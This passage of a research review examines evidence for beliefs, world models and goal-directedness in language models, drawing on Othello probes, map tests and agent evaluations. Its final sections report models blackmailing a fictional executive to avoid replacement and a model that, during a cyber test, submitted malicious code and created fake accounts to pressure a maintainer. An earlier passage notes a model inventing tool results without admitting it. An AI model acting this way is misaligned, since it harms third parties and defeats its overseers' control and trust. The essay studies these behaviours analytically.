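They also used the method to intervene on something like a belief. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but a line of code earlier in the prompt rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the verbalizer's description so that even numbers were penalized, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the network's activity at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often,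 and a random change of the same kind had less effect. This is more convincing than adding a state about New York, because the edit changed the description of the reward without mentioning which number to choose.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, question whether the edited state was a belief. The model would have responded the same way if the state had represented the task instructions or a disposition towards a particular output. More broadly, they object that a description can be good enough to reconstruct a state without explaining what the state does. Further interventions could help distinguish these possibilities. Suppose the code rewarded odd numbers and the user asked for an even one. If changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description only promotes odd numbers, the model should still give odd ones. If the change alters a belief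 about the reward, the model should give even numbers, and it should also answer differently when asked which numbers earn points.

The verbalizer may also just be guessing at the text near the token, a problem known as text inversion. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested for this with twelve models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of positions, so they did more than copy the text, but the verbalizer might have inferred the word from the hints.

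Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found better evidence that the descriptions can reveal what a model does not report. They gave Qwen3-8B essays in English and asked for the writer's native language. With nearly every wording of the question, it answered more accurately from descriptions of its own internal activity than from the essay. The same was true when it had to identify a book's period or a blogger's age. They also reduced the number of false claims in the descriptions by rewarding accurate ones near the end of training. Rewarding accuracy throughout had made the descriptions vague.

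Their results were less encouraging when they tested whether the descriptions could explain a model's choices. In one test, a misleading mark beside an option sometimes led the model to choose a wrong answer, and the task was to tell from a description whether it would have answered differently without the mark. Performance stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method helped. Bazzani and Mossing cite similar work by Karvonen and colleagues, who tried to predict whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. In that work, several tools for reading internal activity, including this one, did no better than reading the transcript. This is a serious limitation if we attribute beliefs to a model to predict what it will do.

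Another tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how small changes at one layer affect what comes later, and uses this to list the words a state stands for. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a version that more reliably identifies the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy tools that monitor internal activity directly.

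### Does the behaviour have to come first?

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that researchers are looking inside the network too early. They give an example from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish change their electrical signals when they meet, to avoid jamming each other. Scientists had studied this response by applying signals to the whole fish. They realised only after watching fish hunt that such signals were mainly communication, and that prey produced much more localised ones. They then applied localised signals and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

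Friedman and Duede's main example for language models is the difference between believing a claim and accepting it, which means treating it as true for some purpose. A lawyer preparing a defence may accept that her client is innocent even if she doesn't believe it. Belief should respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while acceptance can change with what is at stake. Both can be accurate, fairly coherent, present across subjects and used to produce behaviour, so a state might meet all four criteria without being a belief. To tell them apart, researchers have to vary the evidence and the practical stakes independently and see which one changes the state.

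The New York experiment comes close to doing this. Crediting the false answer to a more reliable source, which gives the model evidence, made that answer more dominant. Telling the model to treat the user as authoritative had the same effect, though this is mostly an instruction about what to do. In Gemma, changing the instruction from "trust your own knowledge" to "trust the user" moved the score by 0.48, while changing the source from unreliable to reliable moved it by only 0.18. The researchers' "belief dominance" therefore seems to be at least partly acceptance, or preparation for the answer the model is about to give.

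This supports Friedman and Duede's view that researchers must first specify how a belief would behave. Internal evidence can still be informative, because the measurement itself revealed the problem. A well-designed intervention also specifies the behaviour in advance, as the experiment with odd and even numbers did. Friedman and Duede accept that work on internal mechanisms may produce important results, but deny that it is the largest part of the explanation. Research at the companies has moved somewhat towards their view. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team has turned from reverse-engineering whole networks to practical problems on which it can measure progress.

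Behaviour alone can also be too ambiguous to show what a model believes, especially as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it could not complete because a tool was broken, and selected the cases in which it invented results without admitting it. It is hard to tell from these transcripts whether the model had confused itself or knew that the results were made up. Some descriptions of its internal activity when it invented the results included phrases like "mock license records", which would be an odd way to represent records it took to be real.

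## Tests for a world model in games, maps and unfamiliar environments

In a small artificial world, researchers can compare what a network has learned with the truth. A short program can work out the position in a board game after any list of moves, or the intersection that a list of turns leads to. Researchers usually have no such independent record of what the network ought to contain when they read a belief from a chatbot's activity. In a small world, they also control the training data and know what the network has never seen. But a network trained only on board games is much simpler than a chatbot, and findings about one may not hold for the other.

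In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Melanie Mitchell describes a scale by Jacob Andreas of MIT that ranks world models by the questions they can answer. The lowest level is a look-up table, which only returns stored answers. A map of the solar system shows which planet is nearest the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where the planets will be tomorrow. A simulator can work out how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were 5% heavier. A network might answer the questions at one level but fail those at the next.

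### Othello

Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show the current board.

For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained the Othello network mentioned earlier on the move lists of 20 million random legal games. The network is a small language model with eight layers. After training, its first choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. To check that it had not memorised games, they picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without the games that began with it, a quarter of all possible games. That network's error rate was still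 0.02%.

Li and colleagues' best probes had an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for probes on an untrained network. The researchers then edited the trained network's activity to change the colour of one disc. Judged by the altered board, the predicted moves contained an average of 0.12 mistakes per position after the edit, compared with 2.68 without it. The method worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce, so the network was not simply switching to a familiar position.

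Li and colleagues thought the network stored the board in a complicated form, because linear probes trained to label squares as black, white or empty misjudged more than 20% of them. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the network instead records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy, and adding one fixed list of numbers at each layer was enough to change the network's record of a disc's colour. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researchers looked for the wrong categories.

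OthelloGPT seems to use both a record of the board and shortcuts to find legal moves. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), earlier studies support a two-step account in which the network updates its record of the board and then uses it to find the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found this account incomplete because, from about halfway through a game, the network sometimes had all the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. This became more common towards the end, when a larger share of the empty squares are legal moves and a shortcut may be enough. Altering the record still changed the network's predictions late in the game.

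The accuracy of the probes also needs a baseline. Someone who knew which squares each player had chosen could fill in much of the board without working out which discs had changed colour. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses the accuracy of this method as the baseline and counts only accuracy above it as evidence that the network tracks the changes. It concludes that the case for a world model is strongest with the "mine" and "yours" labels.

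In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) added up the probability the network gives to all illegal moves, instead of checking only its first choice. The total was low early in the game but reached about 7% by the 58th move, so a program that picks moves at random from these probabilities would break the rules more often than the 0.01% suggests. Probes could also tell illegal moves apart by whether they used an occupied square, trapped nothing, or would have been legal only for the opponent. This is weaker evidence that the network grasps the rules than it may seem, because training to predict legal moves already forces it to separate them from illegal ones. Cao and colleagues have not yet tested whether altering the activity these probes read changes the network's moves.

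Larger language models can learn Othello too. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, every model made errors on fewer than 0.1% of next moves. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%, well above the 0.2% expected from adding two error rates of 0.1%. The models may have trouble updating the board after a move they have just chosen. Yuan and Søgaard also found that the models' internal features matched closely after a simple transformation, and took this as strong evidence that all of them had learned the layout of the board. The features could also match because models trained on the same games learned the same shortcuts.

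### Two routes to the same place

A program can make legal moves in a game almost every time without any information about the board. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all of them are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

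We may therefore have to look many moves ahead to find out what a network has learned. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the theory of formal languages, guarantees that in any world with a finite number of states and fixed rules, if two states differ, some sequence of moves is possible from one and impossible from the other. Vafa and colleagues turn this into two tests. Sequence compression checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after two routes to the same state. Sequence distinction checks whether it accepts different continuations after routes to different states.

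Suppose one-way streets connect six intersections like this:

```
C → D → E
↑   ↑   ↓
A → B   F
```

From A, "east, north" and "north, east" both lead to D. The only way on from D is east to E and then south to F. If a network allows "east, south" after the first route but not after the second, it fails the compression test, because it treats one place as two.

The route "north" leads to C, and "north, east" leads to D. East is the only legal turn at both places, so a network could get the next turn right without distinguishing C from D. But "east, east" is possible from C and not from D. Recall is the share of such distinguishing continuations that the network gets right, and precision is the share of the distinctions it makes that are real. If the network allows both "east, east" and "east, north" from C and neither from D, its recall is perfect but its precision is one half, since no street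 leads north from D.

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to networks trained on taxi rides in Manhattan. Each ride was given as an origin and destination, followed by a list of compass directions. One network learned from the shortest routes, another from the fastest routes when traffic slowed some streets, and a third from random walks.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Location read by probe | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes with 10% detours |
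|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest in traffic | about 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The first network found the shortest route for 97% of pairs of places that it had not seen in training. But when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with other legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%.

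The compression test is strict. For each pair of routes, the researchers sampled 30 complete continuations of the first route, and the network failed if it ruled out a turn in any of them when they followed the second route. If the samples are independent, rejecting only 2.3% of continuations is enough to lower the score to 50%, and rejecting 7.4% lowers it to 10%. So the networks may have been more consistent than their scores suggest.

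However, random slips alone do not explain their mistakes. When Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, it contained impossible streets, such as one labelled north-west that ran east. They then drew a map from correct routes in which they had corrupted turns at random, as often as the network made mistakes, and this map was much closer to the real one.

Training data made a large difference. A set of shortest routes contains no examples of recovering from a wrong turn, while random walks cross the same streets in many orders. Similarly, the Othello network that Li and colleagues trained on random games scored 98% on compression, while the one they trained on about 140,000 real games, mostly from championships, scored 0%. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of the moves with other legal ones, the network trained on random games still produced valid games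 97% of the time, compared with 5% for the one trained on real games. So the original evidence for an internal board holds up well for the network trained on random games but does not extend to the one trained on real games.

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote for their own purposes, which is more like championship games than random ones. But a large collection of text also describes the same facts in many ways, just as random walks cover the same streets by many routes. Neither result therefore settles what language models learn.

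Vafa and colleagues also tested general language models on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. Two sets of clues that leave the same arrangements possible should allow the same further clues, and the compression test checks whether a model treats them that way. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues determined the seating, but scored only 21% on compression. The best of the eight models, Qwen 1.5 110B, scored 53%. This test is strict as well, since a model failed on a pair of clue sets if its verdicts differed on any of five further clues. A model that judged each clue correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would score about 37%. The low scores may therefore reflect occasional reasoning mistakes more than a faulty representation of the puzzle. All eight models are also much less capable than current ones.

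### What a trained network assumes about a new task

A network may also have learned about its world but use that knowledge only for its original task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) examine a network's inductive bias, meaning the assumptions it relies on when it has little data.

In one Othello test, researchers gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, so all games that reached the same board had the same label. They fine-tuned a trained network on 100 labelled examples, recorded its guesses for other games, and repeated this with 100 different sets of labels. If the network bases its guesses on the board, it should always give the same label to two games that have reached the same board, and often give different labels to games that have reached different boards.

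On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike, while an untrained one scored 0.71. For telling different boards apart, the trained network scored 0.62 and the untrained one 0.84. The trained network's lower score for telling boards apart is less worrying, because a learner with only 100 examples may sensibly guess that similar boards have the same label. Its score for treating the same board alike is harder to excuse, because a network whose internal state depended only on the board would do this every time.

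The trained network tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned another type of network to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed the same moves as the real one. This makes sense because predicting the next move had only required knowing which moves were allowed.

The paper's other results give more support to the idea of an internal board. The researchers fine-tuned networks to identify which player had more discs. The transformer already trained to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for an untrained one. When the task was to identify which half of the board held more black discs, the figures were 96.5% and 85.5%. Learning to predict moves had therefore given the network a good deal of information about the board that it could use in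 other tasks, even though it did not sort games by board when the labels were arbitrary.

A second experiment concerned planets. Kepler predicted their orbits from geometric patterns decades before Newton explained those patterns by a force, and Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network would get as far as Newton. They trained a transformer on 10 million sequences from simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force between each planet and its sun, which by Newton's law is

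$$F\propto\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. A program searched for the formula that best described the network's predictions. On five samples of solar systems it found five different formulas, all of them wrong, and some of them did not depend on distance at all. When the researchers gave a very simple method the true masses and distances, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

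The comparison is a little unfair, because a planet's mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the network could not have inferred that mass from the positions. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two known forces from each test system in the training data, so that only the distance still varied. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the formula was wrong again. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a network can predict orbits without learning to work in terms of forces.

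In a smaller version of the test for general language models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received a planet's positions and ten of its 450 force values, and had to predict the rest. The prompt did not say that the values were forces, and most predictions were poor. All three models could surely have stated Newton's law if asked, so they seem to have missed that it applied. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models may do better.

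### Space and time in general language models

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark reported that linear probes could estimate where a place is, or when an event happened, from a language model's internal activity as it processed the name. On Andreas's scale, this is a map. Such a map may not require much understanding of geography, because nearby cities tend to appear in the same texts, and much simpler programs that only track which words occur together also recover some of these relationships. To show that a model uses its map, researchers would need to change a city's location in the network's activity and check whether the model's distance estimates and routes changed too.

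In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama 3.2 3B represents sentences such as "The cup is above the table." They tested whether the geometry of these representations matched ordinary space, with "above" and "below" pointing in opposite directions and "above and to the left" equal to the sum of "above" and "to the left." Linear probes identified the spatial relation almost perfectly. But each sentence contained a word for the relation, so the probes may have detected that word rather than the arrangement of objects.

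The geometry depended on how the researchers measured it. In the network's full activity at layer 24, "in front" and "behind" were 84 degrees from exact opposites, which makes them nearly unrelated. When the researchers reduced the activity to the three dimensions in which the relations differed most, the gap fell to 6 degrees. The gap between combined directions and the sums of their parts fell from about 67 degrees to 6. A small, orderly space may well exist inside a much larger and messier one, though choosing those three dimensions probably created some of the order. Tehenan and colleagues also report that altering the activity within this space affects the model's predictions. A harder test would give the model "The cup is above the table" and "The book is above the cup", and look for the position of the book relative to the table, which neither sentence states.

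When a model keeps track of who is doing what in a story, its internal record has to change as the story goes on. In that respect it is like an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system with moving parts. Mitchell knew of little evidence that language models contain anything like a detailed simulator of cause and effect.

### Learning an unfamiliar environment

The tests so far measure what a network learned in training. ARC-AGI-3 instead uses small, game-like environments without instructions, so an AI agent has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1%.

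By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on that setup, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

These scores are strong evidence that models can learn the rules of an unfamiliar environment well enough to reach a goal in it. Developers may have trained newer models on similar games, but a model would still have to find out how each new game works, and memorized answers from old games would be of little use.

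However, the difference of almost 30 points between the two setups shows that the result depends on more than the network. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, use the word "harness" for the code around a model that builds its prompts, calls tools and keeps track of a task. If a harness kept notes about what each action did, part of the world model would be in those notes. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) argues that the world models of today's agents are often fragmented across prompts, weights, stored data, tools and code, which makes them hard to inspect and update. This may not matter to someone who only wants the task done, but a researcher who looked for the whole world model in the network's activity would miss part of it.

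A high score also doesn't show how the agent represents the game. The agent can look at the screen after every action, while the Othello and taxi networks had to infer their position from a list of moves. It may therefore need to represent only how each action changes the current screen. The theorem that general agents contain world models doesn't resolve this, because it requires success at a wide range of goals in one environment, and each game tests only its own goals. To learn more, researchers could stop the agent halfway through, hide the screen, and ask it to predict the result of a long series of actions. They could also reach the same position by two routes and compare its predictions, or change one rule and see which of its other predictions change.

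### One unified model or many local rules

Researchers still disagree about whether networks learn a single model of their world or many local rules that each work only in a limited range of cases. The difference matters in practice when something changes. Mitchell describes a program that played the video game Breakout very well until researchers moved the paddle by a few pixels. Its performance then collapsed, apparently because it had learned particular patterns of pixels rather than a general concept of a paddle.

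The Othello network supports both readings. Cao and colleagues describe a neuron, found by other researchers, that fires after a certain kind of capture and updates the network's record of the board. Its rule is roughly that if someone has just played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to the opponent. The rule applies only to those squares, and later layers correct its occasional errors. The network seems to compute the board with a great many rules like this. Yet together they produce a nearly perfect record of the board, and changing one disc in that record changes the predicted moves as the rules of Othello require.

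So a network can build a unified picture of the world piece by piece. A small network may have to work in roughly this way. A person updates the board after each move, but Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need about as many layers as there are moves to do the same. This one has eight layers for up to 60 moves. Cao and colleagues also cite work on networks trained on sequences from a process whose state is hidden. These networks represent the correct probabilities for the hidden state, and compute them by adding up small corrections from each earlier token. A language model that reasons in writing is less limited, since it can write out the whole board after every move.

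The evidence against a unified model comes mainly from tests outside the networks' usual conditions, such as detours for the taxi networks, odd moves for the championship network, and a question about forces for the planet network. The failures on these tests show that good predictions do not guarantee a unified model. They are weaker evidence that networks never learn one, because the networks trained on random games and random walks handled detours well.

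Li and colleagues removed a quarter of all games from training, but the captures in those games also occurred in the rest, so a network with a separate rule for each part of the board would have passed. To distinguish such a network from one with a general rule, researchers could remove every game with a certain kind of capture in one corner and keep similar captures elsewhere. If the network handled the missing capture correctly the first time, it would have learned a general rule, and if it failed only in that corner, it would have learned a separate rule for each place.

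That experiment tests whether the rules are general. To test whether different tasks share one picture of the board, researchers could fine-tune a network to predict both the legal moves and which player has more discs, then edit its internal activity to change the colour of a single disc. If the tasks share a picture, both answers should change. If only the predicted legal moves changed, the network would have a separate picture for each task.

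An equivalent test for a general language model would be to tell it that a bridge has closed, then ask for routes, travel times and the neighbourhoods that are now hard to reach, from many starting points. A model with a unified map should get nearly all of these right from that one fact, while a model with local rules would probably reroute commonly requested journeys but still send some others across the bridge.

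## Evidence from models acting as agents

A single choice is weak evidence of whether a model pursues a goal. A model asked to choose between a fall in global poverty and a kayak only has to write one letter. An agent repairing a program has to keep the same aim over hundreds of steps. It has to take actions that are useful only for what they lead to, such as reading an error log, and try something else when its first repair fails. If it does all this, its goal explains a long series of actions that would otherwise seem unrelated, and helps us predict what it will do when something gets in its way.

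Goal-directedness is the degree to which pursuit of a particular goal explains a system's behaviour, so a system can be goal-directed and still fail. Suppose a delivery robot never reaches the right house. Its motor may be too weak for the hill, its map may show the house on the wrong street, or it may have stopped pursuing the goal. A robot that drives straight to the wrong street because of its map is just as goal-directed as one that delivers the parcel. Correcting the map will get that robot to the right house, but it will not help one that has stopped pursuing the goal.

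### How much of its ability does a model use?

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate models' effort from their ability. They had models stack virtual blocks by typing commands. In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks chosen from a set of three, four or five. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall, and each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For an 8 cm block, one measurement is typically off by about 0.8 cm, but the average of 16 is typically off by only about 0.2 cm. The researchers told the models that they could measure repeatedly, which would help them choose the two tallest blocks.

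To find out how well each model could measure, the researchers separately asked it to estimate the height of a single block. They then simulated an agent that made errors of the same size on every block and picked the two that seemed tallest. This gave the result to expect if the model used its full ability. The score for goal-directedness is

$$GD=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R]-\mathbb{E}[R_0]}{\mathbb{E}[R_c]-\mathbb{E}[R_0]},$$

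where $R$ is the model's actual result, $R_0$ is the result of acting at random and $R_c$ is the result of the simulated agent. If random choices give a tower of 15 cm on average, full ability gives 17 cm and the model manages 16 cm, its score is 0.5. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 by doing as well as its measurements allow.

In other tasks, the models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, either by naming the blocks for each tower or by building the towers. While the models were building, the program replaced 20% of their actions with random ones and sometimes added an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. Of the eight models, all from early 2025 or before, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Most models fell short, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per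 block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once and got three readings above 10 cm, which is taller than any block could be. It wrote that it should probably measure the blocks again, but carried on without doing so.

A model's score can differ a lot from its skill. GPT-4o built towers almost perfectly when that was its only task, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan them, so it got a lower score. The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same across tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly general. The ranking also broadly matched the results of a persistence test, except for the Gemini models. In that test, a tower of 15 blocks kept collapsing and the model could rebuild it or give up. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat.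 Similarly, in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, models wrote better essays when told that a competition was important.

The method assumes that models make a full effort on the small tasks. If a model is also careless when it measures a single block, the method will underestimate its ability and give it too high a score. A model with goals can also score low. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which could lead a model to stop measuring early. They also had to leave out reasoning models because these frequently invented the environment's responses. The scores therefore describe older models, though researchers could apply the same method to current agents.

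### Mistakes that make sense on the agent's own map

An agent with a wrong map can fail even if it uses all its ability. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, first released in February 2026, Arghal, Chen and colleagues tried to recover an agent's map from its internal activity and judge its moves by that map.

The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model. It received a square grid as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, the goal and its own position, and moved one square at a time. Its instructions were to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open rooms to mazes. The agent made ten attempts at each grid, each limited to 1.5 times the number of steps in the shortest route.

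The agent made optimal moves less often on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Its performance did not change significantly when Arghal and colleagues reflected or rotated the grids, or swapped the start and the goal. They take this as evidence that the agent responds to the task and not to incidental features of a grid. The evidence is weak if the original grids had no preferred direction, because an agent that was better at moving right would then gain on some rotated grids about as much as it lost on others.

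The tests with keys are more informative. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time, so it could take a detour that a later step required. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked it up in 17% of attempts. Only about 3% of its moves were mistakes, but three quarters of those were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. This association might also explain some of the agent's success with the door, but the agent usually ignored the key when there was nothing to unlock.

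To decode the map, the researchers trained probes to label each square from the model's activity just before it began to reason. On grids 11 squares wide, a small neural network probe labelled 76% of squares correctly, compared with 39% for a linear probe. The decoded map was coarse, showing walls in poor detail and marking several neighbouring squares as the goal. The most likely position it gave for the agent or the goal was, on average, less than two steps off.

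They then worked out which moves would be optimal on the decoded map. Averaged over grid sizes, 57.9% of the agent's mistakes on the real grid were optimal moves on this map. The share depended heavily on the density of walls:

| Wall density | Moves optimal on real grid | Moves optimal on decoded map | Mistakes that were optimal on decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
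| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 (maze) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Many apparent failures may therefore have been sensible attempts to reach the goal using a faulty map. But some of the matches must be due to chance, because there are only four possible moves and one or two of them are usually optimal on any map. The share of matches was also lowest in mazes, where the agent made the most mistakes.

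The agent's moves give another reason to doubt that the decoded map is what it believed. Averaged over grid sizes, 86.9% of its moves were optimal on the real grid but only 82.5% on the decoded map. Of the moves that looked like mistakes on the decoded map, between 61% and 87%, depending on grid size, were optimal on the real grid. In those cases, the agent probably had information that the probe missed. It could also look at the grid again while it reasoned, since attention can return to any part of the prompt. Arghal and colleagues found that the decoded maps explained more of the moves when the researchers considered several possible positions for the agent and the goal. But considering more positions makes more moves count as optimal, whatever the agent believes.

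The study does not show that the agent used the decoded map. The researchers replaced the network's internal activity with activity from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing it at a single layer did not change the chosen move in any of 456 trials. Replacing it at every layer did change the move, but this replaces everything the network has computed about the grid, which is almost the same as showing it another grid.

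There was some evidence of planning. A decoder predicted the model's next move 66% of the time from its activity after reasoning, compared with 42% from its activity before reasoning. From the activity before reasoning, the decoder got the first five moves all right 7% of the time. Random guessing would do so only 0.1% of the time, but it is a very weak baseline because routes often continue in one direction.

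The agent did badly when fog hid parts of the grid, and so did the much stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking. Both backtracked needlessly and moved towards dead ends they had already seen. Their reasoning was almost entirely about the next step and rarely mentioned what they had already tried. An agent like this may aim for the goal and still be unable to pursue it well. Newer models have successfully explored the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, which suggests that this weakness has become less severe.

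### Harmful actions to protect an assigned goal

What an agent will sacrifice for a goal is also evidence of how much the goal matters to its choices. In earlier safety tests, for example, models blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. Researchers usually reported how often this happened, which does not explain why. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, varied the goal, the harm and how the model encountered the conflict between them. They tested one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 252 conflicts, each pairing one of 14 goals with one of 18 harms.

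They first asked the model which of two goals would be worse to lose, and which of two harms was more severe. From the answers they gave each goal a score for importance and each harm a score for severity. They used the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing item $i$ over item $j$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$\Pr(i\text{ over }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_i-u_j)}}.$$

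In separate prompts, they set each goal against each harm and asked the model to choose between protecting the goal by doing harm and refusing. They then tried to predict $D_{ij}$, the log-odds of the harmful choice, from the two scores:

$$D_{ij}\approx\alpha+\beta_G G_i-\beta_H H_j.$$

Here $G_i$ is the importance of the goal and $H_j$ the severity of the harm, both in standard deviations from the average. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0 and both slopes are 2. If the goal is one standard deviation above average and the harm is half a standard deviation above average, the log-odds are 2 − 1 = 1, so the model picks the harm 73% of the time. If the harm is instead two standard deviations above average, the model picks it 12% of the time.

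The equation explained 56% of the variation among conflicts left out of the fitting, while the importance of the goal alone explained 23% and the severity of the harm alone explained 30%. The equation did almost as well on goals whose conflicts were all left out of the fitting. Letting the effect of a goal depend on the harm explained little more. So the model seems to weigh the goal against the harm fairly systematically. But giving every goal and harm its own freely fitted effect explained 81%, so the two scores leave out much of what influences the model's decisions.

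Harmful choices are not always bad ones, since a small harm may be justified if it prevents a disaster. They also depended strongly on how the model encountered the conflict. Jaipersaud and Creager turned 94 of the conflicts into short stories and simulated mailboxes:

| Setting | Harmful outcomes |
|---|---|
| Story, choice between two letters | 37.5% |
| Story, model describes its next action | 47.8% |
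| Story, model acts by calling a tool | 73.8% |
| Mailbox, messages open, prompt says that only the harmful action protects the goal | 45.3% |
| Mailbox, messages open, model must work this out | 25.4% |
| Mailbox, model must also find the messages | 2.8% |

The story itself made refusal more likely. It lowered the log-odds of the harmful choice by about 7.5, enough to turn a 99% chance into roughly 5%. The conflicts mostly kept their order from least to most likely to end in harm. Calling a tool made the harmful choice more likely, mainly because a larger share of the responses that reached a decision were harmful.

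The rate of harmful action in the last row is only 2.8%, but in 84% of those runs the model neither took the harmful action nor refused. It may have failed to find the relevant messages, misunderstood them or stopped trying, and we can't tell which from the rate alone. When it did reach a decision, it refused more than four times out of five. If a more capable agent always reached a decision and split its decisions the same way, it would do harm in about 17% of runs. The low rate therefore partly reflects weak pursuit of the goal, and may not carry over to better agents.

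Jaipersaud and Creager also tested whether the model acts on a choice it has apparently just made. They inserted either a harmful answer or a refusal into the transcript, then asked the model to act. It took the harmful action about 98% of the time after the harmful answer and 3% after the refusal. The model's actions matched the earlier answer far more consistently than in most of the results on stated probabilities and bets. However, the earlier answer was part of the model's input here, while in the experiments on bets the two answers being compared usually came from separate conversations.

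### The incident of July 2026

In designed studies, researchers choose the goal and the harm in advance, but in July 2026 a model found a harmful route that its testers had not planned. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing whether models could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had turned on internet access and turned off safeguards against cyberattacks. According to UK AISI, models took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such action in nine of 43 runs of the company's model Claude Mythos 5.

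In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

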